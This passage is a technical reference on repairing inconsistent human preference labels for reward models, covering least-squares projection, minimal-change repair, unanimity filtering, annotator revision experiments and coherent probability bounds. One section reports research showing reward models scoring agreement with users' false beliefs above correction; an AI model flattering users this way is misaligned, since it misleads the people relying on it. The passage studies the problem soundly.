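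Projection also weakens strong preferences that are part of a cycle. Suppose the true strengths, in log-odds, are 3 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 4 for A over C. The annotator records the first two correctly but enters the third as C over A by 1. The table shows the strengths that HodgeRank, a least-squares method, fits to these three labels, first alone and then as part of a complete set of comparisons among eight responses in which every other label is correct.

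| Pair | True strength | Recorded | Repaired, three responses | Repaired, eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 (95%) | 3 | 1.33 (79%) | 2.38 (91%) |
| B over C | 1 (73%) | 1 | −0.67 (34%) | 0.38 (59%) |
| A over C | 4 (98%) | −1 | 0.67 (66%) | 2.75 (94%) |

With three responses, the wrong label weakens one correct preference and reverses the other. With n responses, the gap between the two mislabelled responses keeps 2/n of the error, and every other gap involving either one picks up 1/n. Extra responses help because each one adds another way to compare A with C. Extra parts on a form don't help in this way because they only add answers to the same equation.

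Both effects are derived rather than measured. The Topological Consensus Rewards experiments included HodgeRank, but they measured the quality of the trained model's answers, not how the gaps changed.

### Minimal change turns a narrow majority into a certainty

Suppose five annotators compare A with B and split 3 to 2. Minimal change reverses the two minority votes, so the training target rises from 60% to 100%. On this pair alone, a larger gap would always reduce the loss. A real reward model also learns from similar pairs, though, and in some of them the majority happens to favour the less popular response. If 60% of people prefer one response, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators favours it in

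0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

of such pairs. The fitted gap is then 0.61 instead of 0.41. With nine annotators, the majority favours it 73% of the time and the gap is 1.01. So paying for more votes makes each majority label more reliable but exaggerates the gap further.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a general version for a logistic model, which becomes Bradley–Terry if its inputs are the differences between two responses' features. It assumes that all labellers weigh the features in the same way. Training on every vote recovers the weights. If the features are normally distributed, training on majority labels recovers the weights multiplied by a common factor, which grows like the square root of the number of labellers but doesn't change the order of the responses. Majority labels have an advantage if people's choices don't follow the logistic curve,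 because extra labellers keep improving the order learned from them, while the order learned from separate votes stops improving.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this exaggeration on human labels. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on HelpSteer2, which has three to five. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

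| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, no annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| MultiPref, most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, no annotator rejected the majority's choice | 75% | 72% |
| HelpSteer2, most annotators called a tie | 67% | 63% |

Majority labels roughly doubled the log-odds gaps on MultiPref and raised them by a sixth to a third on HelpSteer2. The order hardly changed. On MultiPref, the two models agreed with individual annotators 66.3% and 64.8% of the time. But keeping every vote didn't teach the model where people disagree. Both models did slightly worse than chance when the researchers used small gaps to pick out the disputed pairs.

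The minority votes that minimal change would reverse were mostly not mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputed pairs and found errors in the responses behind 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Length played a part in 38% and 44%. (A disagreement could have several causes.)

Reversing a label because a reward model disagrees with it carries a similar risk. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people checked the reversals that different filters proposed. They agreed with 57% of the reversals proposed by an older reward model and 92% of those proposed by two better models together. At 57% agreement, the reversed labels justify a reward gap of only 0.28 between the two responses, yet training treats each label as certain.

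When several repairs are equally small, as in the three-response example, the program has to pick one. Random choices tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a fixed rule may introduce a consistent bias. For example, if the program always ranks the first response in its list highest, and that response always comes from the same language model, the reward model can learn to prefer that language model's style.

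### Discarding exaggerates the agreement that remains

Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A. A developer collects three votes on each of many such pairs and keeps only the unanimous ones. All three annotators choose A in 0.6³ = 21.6% of pairs and B in 0.4³ = 6.4%. The filter keeps 28% of the pairs, and 77% of those favour A. The log-odds of A rise from 0.41 to 1.22.

With groups of three, the gap triples exactly, whatever the original percentage. If a share p of people prefer A, unanimous groups of m people favor A at odds of p^m to (1 − p)^m, so the log-odds are m times as large as for one person.

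| Labels used for pairs with 60% support for A | Pairs kept | Labels for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of nine | 100% | 73% | 1.01 |
| Unanimous groups of three | 28% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Unanimous groups of five | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

If the original votes fit Bradley–Terry, the filtered ones do too, with every score gap multiplied by m, so the developer could in principle undo the exaggeration by dividing the scores by m. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a test of this kind of correction on a classifier of cyberbullying severity, not a reward model. Rescaling the confidence of a model trained on majority labels removed about half of its error above the lowest that any model could achieve. For a reward model, the developer should choose the divisor using individual votes on unfiltered pairs,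 because votes that had passed the filter would make the exaggerated gaps look correct.

Rescaling cannot restore the pairs that the unanimity rule removes. Suppose half of a dataset is pairs with 60% agreement and half is pairs with 95%. The rule keeps 28% of the first half and 86% of the second, so the pairs with 60% agreement fall from half of the training data to a quarter. The reward model then has less evidence about why people disagree on those pairs, such as differences in tone or the amount of detail.

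Annotators may disagree about a pair without finding it hard to judge. *PADMÉ* (2026), which covers data for testing AI evaluators, reports a filter that removed 46 of 150 pairs. The filter tended to remove pairs on which three annotators had disagreed, but the annotators were not significantly less confident about those pairs. With so few pairs removed, the test could have missed a small difference in confidence.

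*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that training on majority labels made a hate-speech classifier overconfident on contested posts. The researchers expect the same effect in reward models but call this an untested hypothesis. Excluding annotators entirely can also change the standard that the labels reflect, as the shift in harm labels after filtering showed.

### Errors that every annotator shares

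No repair based on inconsistency can find an error that leaves the labels consistent. Suppose every annotator's log-odds of preferring response i to response j are

quality(i) − quality(j) + b × (length(i) − length(j)),

where b measures a mistaken liking for long answers. Around any cycle of comparisons, both kinds of difference add up to zero, so Bradley–Terry fits the votes perfectly. The score it learns is quality plus b times length. Projection and minimal change have nothing to correct. Keeping only unanimous groups of three triples the effect of length along with everything else. If a response is worse by 0.6 but gains 1.0 from its length, it wins 60% of the votes before filtering and 77% of the labels after it.

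If one annotator does notice the problem, a repair may remove the correct label. Suppose A and B are short, C and D are long, and the true ranking is A, B, C, D. The labels are:

- C over A, D over A and D over B, all wrong because of length;
- A over B and C over D, both right;
- B over C, which is right because the annotator looked past the length.

Every cycle in these labels includes B over C, so removing that label is the only single deletion that makes the rest consistent. The resulting ranking is C, D, A, B. The true ranking contradicts three labels, so a minimal-change repair would not produce it. Fitting to the unrepaired labels also puts both long responses above both short ones. Discarding every prompt that has a cycle would remove this prompt but keep those where nobody noticed the problem.

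Shapira and colleagues analyse a similar shared error, preferring responses that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that, if a Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, the reward model scores agreement above correction on average exactly when the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement. They then used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger number of candidates increased agreement with the false belief on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These measurements show the error in the scores and its effect on the answers, but they don't show that annotators caused it, because the researchers didn't examine the votes used to train those reward models.

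A developer who knows about a shared error can subtract it from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from increasing agreement. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and the developer must first suspect the error.

### Three studies of noisy labels

Sun and colleagues tested how unrepaired wrong labels affect reward models. They simulated the annotator with a trusted reward model, which chose the truly better response with probability σ(c × true gap). Raising c from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%, with most of the errors on close pairs. They compared Bradley–Terry with a classifier trained to predict from each response separately whether it won, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier's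 performance fell less as errors increased.

With this kind of noise, the model would still learn the right order given enough data, because labels generated by that formula follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with every true score multiplied by c. Errors that depend on length or on a false belief don't have this property. The study also gives a reason to discard some close pairs. When Sun and colleagues trained only on pairs of middling responses to the same prompt, the reward model often failed to improve the choice of answers. Comparing responses to different prompts worked much better, so collecting more varied pairs may be an alternative to deleting close ones.

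Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested discarding on human labels from HH-RLHF. They trained a first reward model on all the pairs, ranked the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two responses, and trained a second on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used each reward model to train a language model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each language model's answers to the responses annotators had chosen.

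| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50%) |

Discarding close pairs helped all three models, although the researchers picked the best result from several subset sizes. With Mistral, training on a random 60% of the data beat training on the full set by 4.5 points, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Performance generally fell when the researchers kept fewer than 50–60% of the pairs. They suspect the reward model then learned a simplified version of people's preferences.

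The second reward models also became more confident as the filter became stricter. Their average predicted accuracy rose, while their actual accuracy on test pairs stayed about the same. We would expect this from the unanimity derivation. Lin and colleagues treat the higher prediction as an improvement, but a model is well calibrated only when its predicted and actual accuracy match. Their filter also ignores which response the annotator chose. A pair with a large gap stays in the data even if the first reward model scored the rejected response much higher, so the filter removes doubtful comparisons but not necessarily wrong ones.

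Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate probability ε that each label is reversed. They adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If p is the model's probability that the recorded winner is better, the loss is

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)).

The label's influence on training is then

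(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

When p is 0.5, a label's influence is 0.5 if it has no chance of being reversed (ε = 0), 0.3 if ε = 0.2, zero if ε = 0.5 and −0.3 if ε = 0.8. The formula therefore keeps, down-weights, discards or reverses a label, depending on ε. The method estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their scores.

To test it, the researchers reversed labels using a rule based on such features and let the method use only the lengths. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model.

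| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing at one fixed rate | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Separate estimate for each label | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The improvement is large, but the artificial errors followed a pattern that the method could learn. Without added errors, its answers won 66.9% of comparisons with the starting model's, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO. The method also can't represent a general preference for long answers, because it uses the average length and the size of the difference, so ε is the same whether the longer or the shorter response won.

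### The comparison that is missing

None of the three studies compares projection, minimal change and discarding on the same human labels. Sun and colleagues did not repair any labels, Lin and colleagues only discarded them, and Xu and colleagues compared training losses. The Topological Consensus Rewards experiments compared HodgeRank with dropping and reversing labels, but the labels came from an AI judge.

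In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) come closest to comparing removal with reversal on human data. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels, and trained language models on the results. Five of the methods had one version that removed suspect pairs and another that reversed them, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. In 16 of these, a separate reward model scored the language model's answers higher after removal than after reversal. Removal beat leaving the data alone in 13 of the 20 cases, and reversal did so in only 3.

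One reason is that many suspect pairs had problems other than a reversed label. In a sample from HelpSteer2, many had prompts that were vague or just greetings, which reversing the label can't fix. Yeh and Li didn't include any form of projection, and they found suspect labels with AI judges, reward models and measures of text quality instead of looking for cycles. They also tested the final language models, so their results don't show how each repair changed a reward model's scores.

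A direct comparison would need several responses per prompt, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have only two. Three people could judge all six pairs of four responses to each of 2,000 prompts, which makes 36,000 judgments, slightly fewer than MultiPref contains. The developer would then train the same reward model, with several random starts, on five versions of the data:

- every vote, with no repair;
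- log-odds projected by least squares, after adding half a vote to each side so that a 3–0 vote doesn't give an infinite value;
- the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, with ties broken at random;
- unanimous pairs only;
- a random sample with as many pairs as the unanimous set.

The last version would separate the effect of selection from the effect of having less data. To test the reward models, ten other people could judge every pair of responses to 300 new prompts. Their votes would show whether each model ranks the responses correctly and whether its score gaps match the share of people who prefer each response, on both close and clear pairs. Some test pairs should differ only in padding, to measure how much each model rewards length.

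The test would measure the gaps more precisely than the order. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the 1,800 test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a difference of less than 1.5 points, but a tripling of the gaps would be easy to see. If dividing the scores by three made the unanimous version match the new votes as well as the unrepaired version did, the exaggeration would be easy to correct. If the unanimous version still did worse on close pairs than the random sample did, the cause would be the contested pairs the filter had removed.

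## Asking people to resolve their own inconsistencies

The repairs described so far use only the recorded answers. The person who gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 may know that the 0.6 was a typing error, and an annotator who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A may remember being unsure about the last pair. A developer can use what they know by showing people their conflicting answers and letting them revise.

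An annotator who sees a cycle in their own choices can respond in three ways. They may change a label, and the developer can then train on the resulting ranking. They may say that the choices need not form a ranking, perhaps because each pair raised a different issue, so any repair would replace labels they stand by. Or they may agree that the choices ought to form a ranking but change none of them, so the developer still doesn't know which label to repair.

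Economists and psychologists have mainly used choices between lotteries to study how people respond to their own inconsistencies. Participants make choices, learn that these break an axiom (a basic rule of rational choice, such as transitivity), and can then choose again. None of the experiments below involved people labelling data for an AI system.

### Arguing for the axiom

Early work concentrated on the independence axiom, which implies that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets:

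| Ticket drawn | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | the shared prize | the shared prize |

If the shared prize is $1 million, many people take the safe option, which then guarantees $1 million. If the shared prize is nothing, many take the risky option. Someone who does both breaks the axiom. This pattern is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais, who thought such choices were reasonable.

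In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, showed them an argument for the position they had not taken, and asked them to choose again. Breaking the axiom remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most followed the axiom in the Allais problem (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, 2020). People's stated views of a rule therefore don't reliably predict whether they will follow it.

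### Showing people their own choices

In their own experiment, which used no arguments, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They presented the same gambles in several forms, such as a two-stage lottery and a single-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. When a student answered differently in two forms, the program showed both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same option in both. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

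The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made their choices consistent in 46.0% of these cases. The program also showed them pairs of answers that already agreed, and they changed only 1.9% of those, so they were not changing answers just because a screen invited them to. But this control doesn't rule out a wish to please, because a student who thought the researchers wanted consistency would also have left the matching pairs alone. The screen may have encouraged that impression by telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere. The researchers recommend using "and" instead.

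When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program invited the student to rank the options. Students did so in 72.9% of cases, and the share of possible cycles that occurred fell from 38.1% at the start to 5.3% at the end of the second session. Part of this drop was automatic because any ranking, even a random one, removes the cycle. Reversing any one label in a three-way cycle also removes it, so a developer can't conclude from a drop in cycles that annotators corrected the right labels.

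Students' final choices matched across the two sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices. If they had resolved conflicts arbitrarily, there would be little reason to expect this increase. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the revisions moved students towards more stable choices.

When students revised their choices, they said about 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both reasons as support for the axiom. The difference matters for labelling, because students who gave the second reason were describing a preference they had formed during the experiment rather than one they had misreported. When students kept an inconsistency, they said 57% of the time that the situations were different enough to justify it, and 25% of the time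 that some of the options were equally good. In a labelling project, equally good options would be a reason to record a tie.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had reached the decision by turning down a safe investment. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, while the overall rate across axioms fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. A general urge to look consistent would probably have reduced this rate too.

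### Letting people choose the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly students, whether they wanted to follow six axioms. The study presented each axiom as a rule that could make lottery choices for them. Participants could accept the rule or keep the choice for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. On average, about 85% accepted each axiom. Participants then made lottery choices themselves. They broke axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and axioms they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

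The researchers then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. If people revise merely because a screen points out a conflict, they should revise just as often to fit the opposite of a rule. To check for this, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A, which creates a cycle. About 11% of participants accepted these opposite rules.

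| Rule that the choices broke | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Its opposite | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

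The laboratory results suggest that many violations, particularly of transitivity, were mistakes. Nobody changed their choices to fit the rule that creates cycles. The last two rows come from a separate online experiment with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the independence axiom and its opposite equally often. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with the axiom and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Some participants may have deferred to the rule on the screen.

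More than a third of conflicts with the axioms ended with the person keeping both the rule and the choices that broke it. Tiredness may be part of the reason. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though that difference could be due to chance. In another version, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice without the rule, so they accepted more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%. A developer who gives annotators a long list of conflicts shouldn't assume that they stand by the labels they leave unchanged near the end.

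The average across six axioms also combines very different results. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, giving each person equal weight. People revised significantly more often to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the latter, someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is no longer available. For the other four axioms, the data don't establish that people meant to break the rule. One of the opposite rules produced only seven conflicts, too few for a useful comparison.

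Bayle and colleagues also warn that two of the transitivity tests contained an option clearly better than the others, so people who broke the axiom there were probably not paying attention. Annotators may be less willing to correct a cycle among three responses of similar quality.

They then tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the axiom and 7% of their violations of its opposite, compared with 71% and 17% in the original laboratory study. The effect appeared in both settings, but the online result may be the better guide for labelling projects with remote annotators. Some online participants may have paid little attention, since 51% of them had accepted the opposite rule.

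### People who stand by their choices

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) contrast Nielsen and Rehbeck's result with that of Humphrey and Kruse, who returned to Slovic and Tversky's design in 2024 with more people and real payments. Each of the 147 participants read an argument against the choices they had just made. Of the 60 who had broken the independence axiom, 53% switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 36% switched to the Allais pattern, which breaks it. The share who broke the axiom stayed at about 41% because similar numbers switched in each direction. Only 19% of all participants broke it both before and after reading the arguments.

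If Humphrey and Kruse had shown only the argument for the axiom, the 53% would have looked like strong evidence that most violations were mistakes. The higher switching rate for that argument suggests that people weren't just obeying whatever they read. But a developer who wants to know whether annotators believe in their revisions should give them equally good arguments for and against revising.

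Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design with this in mind. They dropped the opposite rules, which might have made the axioms look sensible by comparison. They also let 237 participants review all their choices, including the consistent ones, and revise the choices related to each axiom together. Their lottery displays made it easier to see why someone might break a rule. Take these three lotteries:

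| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person might choose Y over X because they would regret getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose Z over Y because they would regret getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z because they would regret getting €9 instead of €24. Each choice has a reason, but together they form a cycle. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 participants made this cycle.

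Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if they ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional (73% for transitivity).

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck depends on who is counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. The restriction leaves out the people most likely to reject the axiom. But without it, declining a rule counts as rejecting it. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, people who agree with a rule have little reason to accept its help if they expect to follow it anyway. Someone who declined the rule, broke it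 by accident and then clicked through the revision screens would count as an intentional violator, so 70% may be too high.

### From lotteries to AI responses

Three of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six axioms apply directly to labelling, because annotators compare responses in pairs or pick the best of several. These are transitivity, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and consistency, which requires someone who picks A over B once to pick A every time the same choice comes up. The other three axioms concern probabilities and payouts, which have no obvious counterpart when someone compares two pieces of text.

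People choosing between lotteries are deciding what they want for themselves, while annotators usually apply somebody else's instructions and can miss a factual error or misread a response. Annotators therefore have more mistakes to correct, so revision may be more useful in labelling than in the lottery experiments. But annotators work for the developer and may fear that inconsistent labels will count against them, which could make them more likely to comply when asked to resolve an inconsistency.

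A person can have good reasons for a preference cycle, but the three football probabilities can't all be right, so at least one has to change. The person can say which one. If they remember typing 0.6 by accident, that is information neither projection nor minimal change can use. If they just add the first two numbers and replace the third with the sum, they have made a minimal change that an algorithm could have made.

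A revision screen for labels could combine the best features of these experiments. It would show all the conflicting labels and responses together, with neutral wording, and let the annotator change any label, record a tie, say they have no opinion, or keep everything and explain why. Some screens would show sets of labels that already agree. The developer should store both the original and revised labels, since a revision may be worse than the label it replaced.

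A further check would help to show whether annotators are correcting mistakes or just complying with the program. On some screens, the program could highlight one randomly chosen label in a three-way cycle. If the highlight has no influence and each annotator reverses one label, they will reverse the highlighted one about a third of the time. A much higher share would mean they are following the highlight.

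The other check is to repeat the revised comparisons after a week or two, with the responses in the opposite order. If the original labels were slips, the new answers should agree with the revised labels well over half the time. With 100 revised pairs from different annotators, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so agreement of 65% would be good evidence that they were slips, and agreement of 55% would not.

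### Who may change a label

When an annotator keeps a contradictory set of labels, the developer has to decide whether to overrule the annotator. The answer depends on why the developer asked for the annotator's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator can have.

In the extension model, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, is an example. In their 2022 paper, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. Under this model, a developer who thinks an annotator is wrong is free to change the label.

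In the evidence model, annotators know something that the developer doesn't. Their labels may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants in this category, because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless". A developer can disagree with the evidence but would be irrational to ignore it.

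In the authority model, annotators decide how the system should behave, and the developer has reason to act on their decision even if it disagrees. Coyne argues that a single annotator doesn't have this authority. The authority requires a group that represents the population, and probably also a developer who has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

Applied to inconsistent labels, the models lead to different rules:

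| Annotator's role | May the developer change a label? | What to ask about a conflict | If the annotator keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Yes, if the developer would have chosen differently | Which choice best fits our guidelines? | The developer decides |
| Evidence about a fact | Yes, if other evidence is stronger | Which answer is most likely to be correct? | Weigh the labels by reliability |
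| Evidence about opinion | Only to correct a recording error | Which choice reflects your view? | Keep the labels and train on vote shares |
| Authority | No, unless an agreed procedure allows it | Which decision should stand? | The labels stand, or the procedure settles the matter |

Several of the repairs in earlier sections therefore suit only some projects. Estimating annotators' reliability from their agreement with one another makes sense when the question has a correct answer, but much less when the aim is to measure opinion. Reversing labels that conflict with a trusted reward model's scores is easy to justify under the extension model if the reward model reflects the developer's judgment, but under the authority model it would override the people who were supposed to decide.

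Majority voting is justified for questions of fact because a majority of competent, independent judges is more likely to be right than one judge. Under the authority model, Coyne describes majority rule as the usual starting point for settling disagreements, though some philosophers dispute it. A 3 to 2 vote can decide which response the system should prefer under this model, but training only on the majority label will still exaggerate the preference.

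Unclear instructions can cause these inconsistencies. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT annotators had to check whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Switching between these standards may produce a cycle, just as switching between criteria may. Before asking annotators to revise their judgments, the developer should say whose standard applies.

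Asking for revisions doesn't help when each annotator is consistent but their combined rankings form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, because no annotator has anything to correct. Under the extension model, the developer can choose among their rankings. Under the authority model, the group needs a tie-breaking rule before anyone votes, because a developer who picks the rule afterwards is in effect picking the winner. Presenting that result as the public's decision would be what Coyne calls misattribution, in which developers credit annotators with a choice the developers made.

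## Showing annotators implied bounds while they label

Instead of asking annotators to revise contradictory answers afterward, software could prevent contradictions by showing the implied bounds, the range of answers to the next question that fit the ones already given. These bounds are easy to calculate, but it is less clear that annotators should see them, because the display can change the answers a reward model learns from.

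### Computing the bounds

De Finetti proved that if a person's answers so far are coherent, the coherent answers to one more question form an interval, which may be a single point. To find the ends of the interval, the software treats the probability of each possible outcome as an unknown. In the football example, the unknowns are h for a home win, d for a draw and l for a home defeat. None can be negative, and they sum to 1. The answer P(A) = 0.5 sets h to 0.5, so P(A or B), which equals h + d, must lie between 0.5 and 1. The answer P(B) = 0.4 then sets d to 0.4, and both bounds become 0.9.

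Every condition here is linear, so linear programming finds the ends of the interval quickly. If the earlier answers contradict each other, no values meet all the conditions and the interval is empty.

Conditional probabilities cause less trouble here than they do in projection. Once a forecaster has put the chance of rain on the second day at 0.8 if the first is wet, the condition is

P(both) − 0.8 × P(first) = 0,

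which is linear because 0.8 is now a fixed number. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, write many kinds of expert statement as conditions of this sort, including ranges and comparisons such as "this cause is more likely than that one".

*Convenient Interactive Computing for Coherent Imprecise Prevision Assessments* (Dickey, 2003) describes a program built on de Finetti's theorem. The program calculates the bounds on a quantity, the user enters a value or range that fits them, and the program recalculates. In Dickey's example, a person from the general population tests positive in a skin test for tuberculosis. The user starts with three judgments: the chance that a person has the disease is between 0.00005 and 0.0001, the test always detects it, and between 5% and 10% of healthy people also test positive. The second column of the table shows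 those ranges and the bounds they imply. The third shows how they change when the user sets the overall chance of a positive test to 0.07.

| Probability | At first | After setting P(positive) to 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Has tuberculosis | 0.00005 to 0.0001 | 0.00005 to 0.0001 |
| Positive test, if healthy | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.06991 to 0.06995 |
| Positive test | 0.05005 to 0.1001 | 0.07 |
| Has tuberculosis, if positive | 0.0005 to 0.0020 | 0.0007 to 0.0014 |

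The new answer narrows the range for the chance of disease after a positive test, as the user probably wanted. It also narrows the range for the false-positive rate from five percentage points to almost a single value, even if the user typed 0.07 without much thought. Dickey's program prints the new intervals, so the user can see both changes. A labelling screen that showed bounds only for the next question would hide the effect on the false-positive rate.

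Dickey also points out that the bounds guarantee coherence for only one new answer at a time. Suppose a form takes P(A) = 0.5 and then shows the other two football questions together, with bounds of 0 to 0.5 for the draw and 0.5 to 1 for "home win or draw". The person can enter 0.4 and 0.6, which are both within bounds but reproduce the original contradiction. The software therefore has to recalculate the bounds after every answer.

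Letting people enter ranges makes the bounds less restrictive. If a person gives 0.4 to 0.5 for a home win and 0.3 to 0.4 for a draw, "home win or draw" can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Dickey's program also accepts a range wider than the implied one, provided the two overlap. The wider range has no effect on later calculations, and the user can narrow it another time.

A developer can also calculate bounds without showing them to anyone. Druzdzel and van der Gaag call their method non-invasive because experts state only what they are willing to state. The software then treats all distributions that fit these statements as equally likely and calculates the probability of each value of a quantity the experts weren't asked about. If an expert stated only P(A) = 0.5, this would spread P(A or B) evenly between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. That average comes from the assumption of equal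 likelihood, so it would make a poor training target, but the developer can use the interval to see how much the next question could add.

### The bounds depend on the standard

For preferences, the software needs a rule for what counts as consistent. If annotators pick a winner from each pair, the rule is transitivity, so once an annotator has preferred A to B and B to C, the only consistent label for A and C is A over C. If annotators give probabilities instead, the bounds depend on which of the three standards from the start of this reference the software uses.

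Suppose an annotator says A is better than B with probability 0.8, and B is better than C with probability 0.8. For the favoured responses to form a ranking, the probability for A over C must be above 0.5. To fit a mixture of rankings, it must be at least 0.6. This second bound is de Finetti's theorem again, with the six possible rankings as the outcomes. The mixture that gives the lowest value puts 0.6 on A > B > C, 0.2 on B > C > A and 0.2 on C > A > B. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability must be exactly 16/17, or about 0.94, because the odds of 4 to 1 for each of the first two pairs multiply to 16 to 1 for A over C.

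| Probability given to each of A over B and B over C | Favoured responses form a ranking | A mixture of rankings fits | Bradley–Terry scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | above 0.5 | at least 0.2 | exactly 0.69 |
| 0.8 | above 0.5 | at least 0.6 | exactly 0.94 |
| 0.9 | above 0.5 | at least 0.8 | exactly 0.99 |

In the first row, an annotator can coherently give A a 0.4 probability of being better than C, even though the favoured responses then form a cycle, so a screen that blocked cycles would reject coherent beliefs.

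A screen that enforced Bradley–Terry would do more damage. An annotator who gives 0.8 to all three comparisons (A over B, B over C and A over C) would have to raise the last to 0.94, which doubles the score gap for that pair from 1.39 to 2.77. The labels would then fit Bradley–Terry perfectly because the screen had rejected any that didn't, and the developer could no longer test whether the model suits the annotators. Making score gaps add up is a choice about the reward model, so the labelling screen should not enforce it. Any bounds the screen shows on stated probabilities should come only from the laws of probability.

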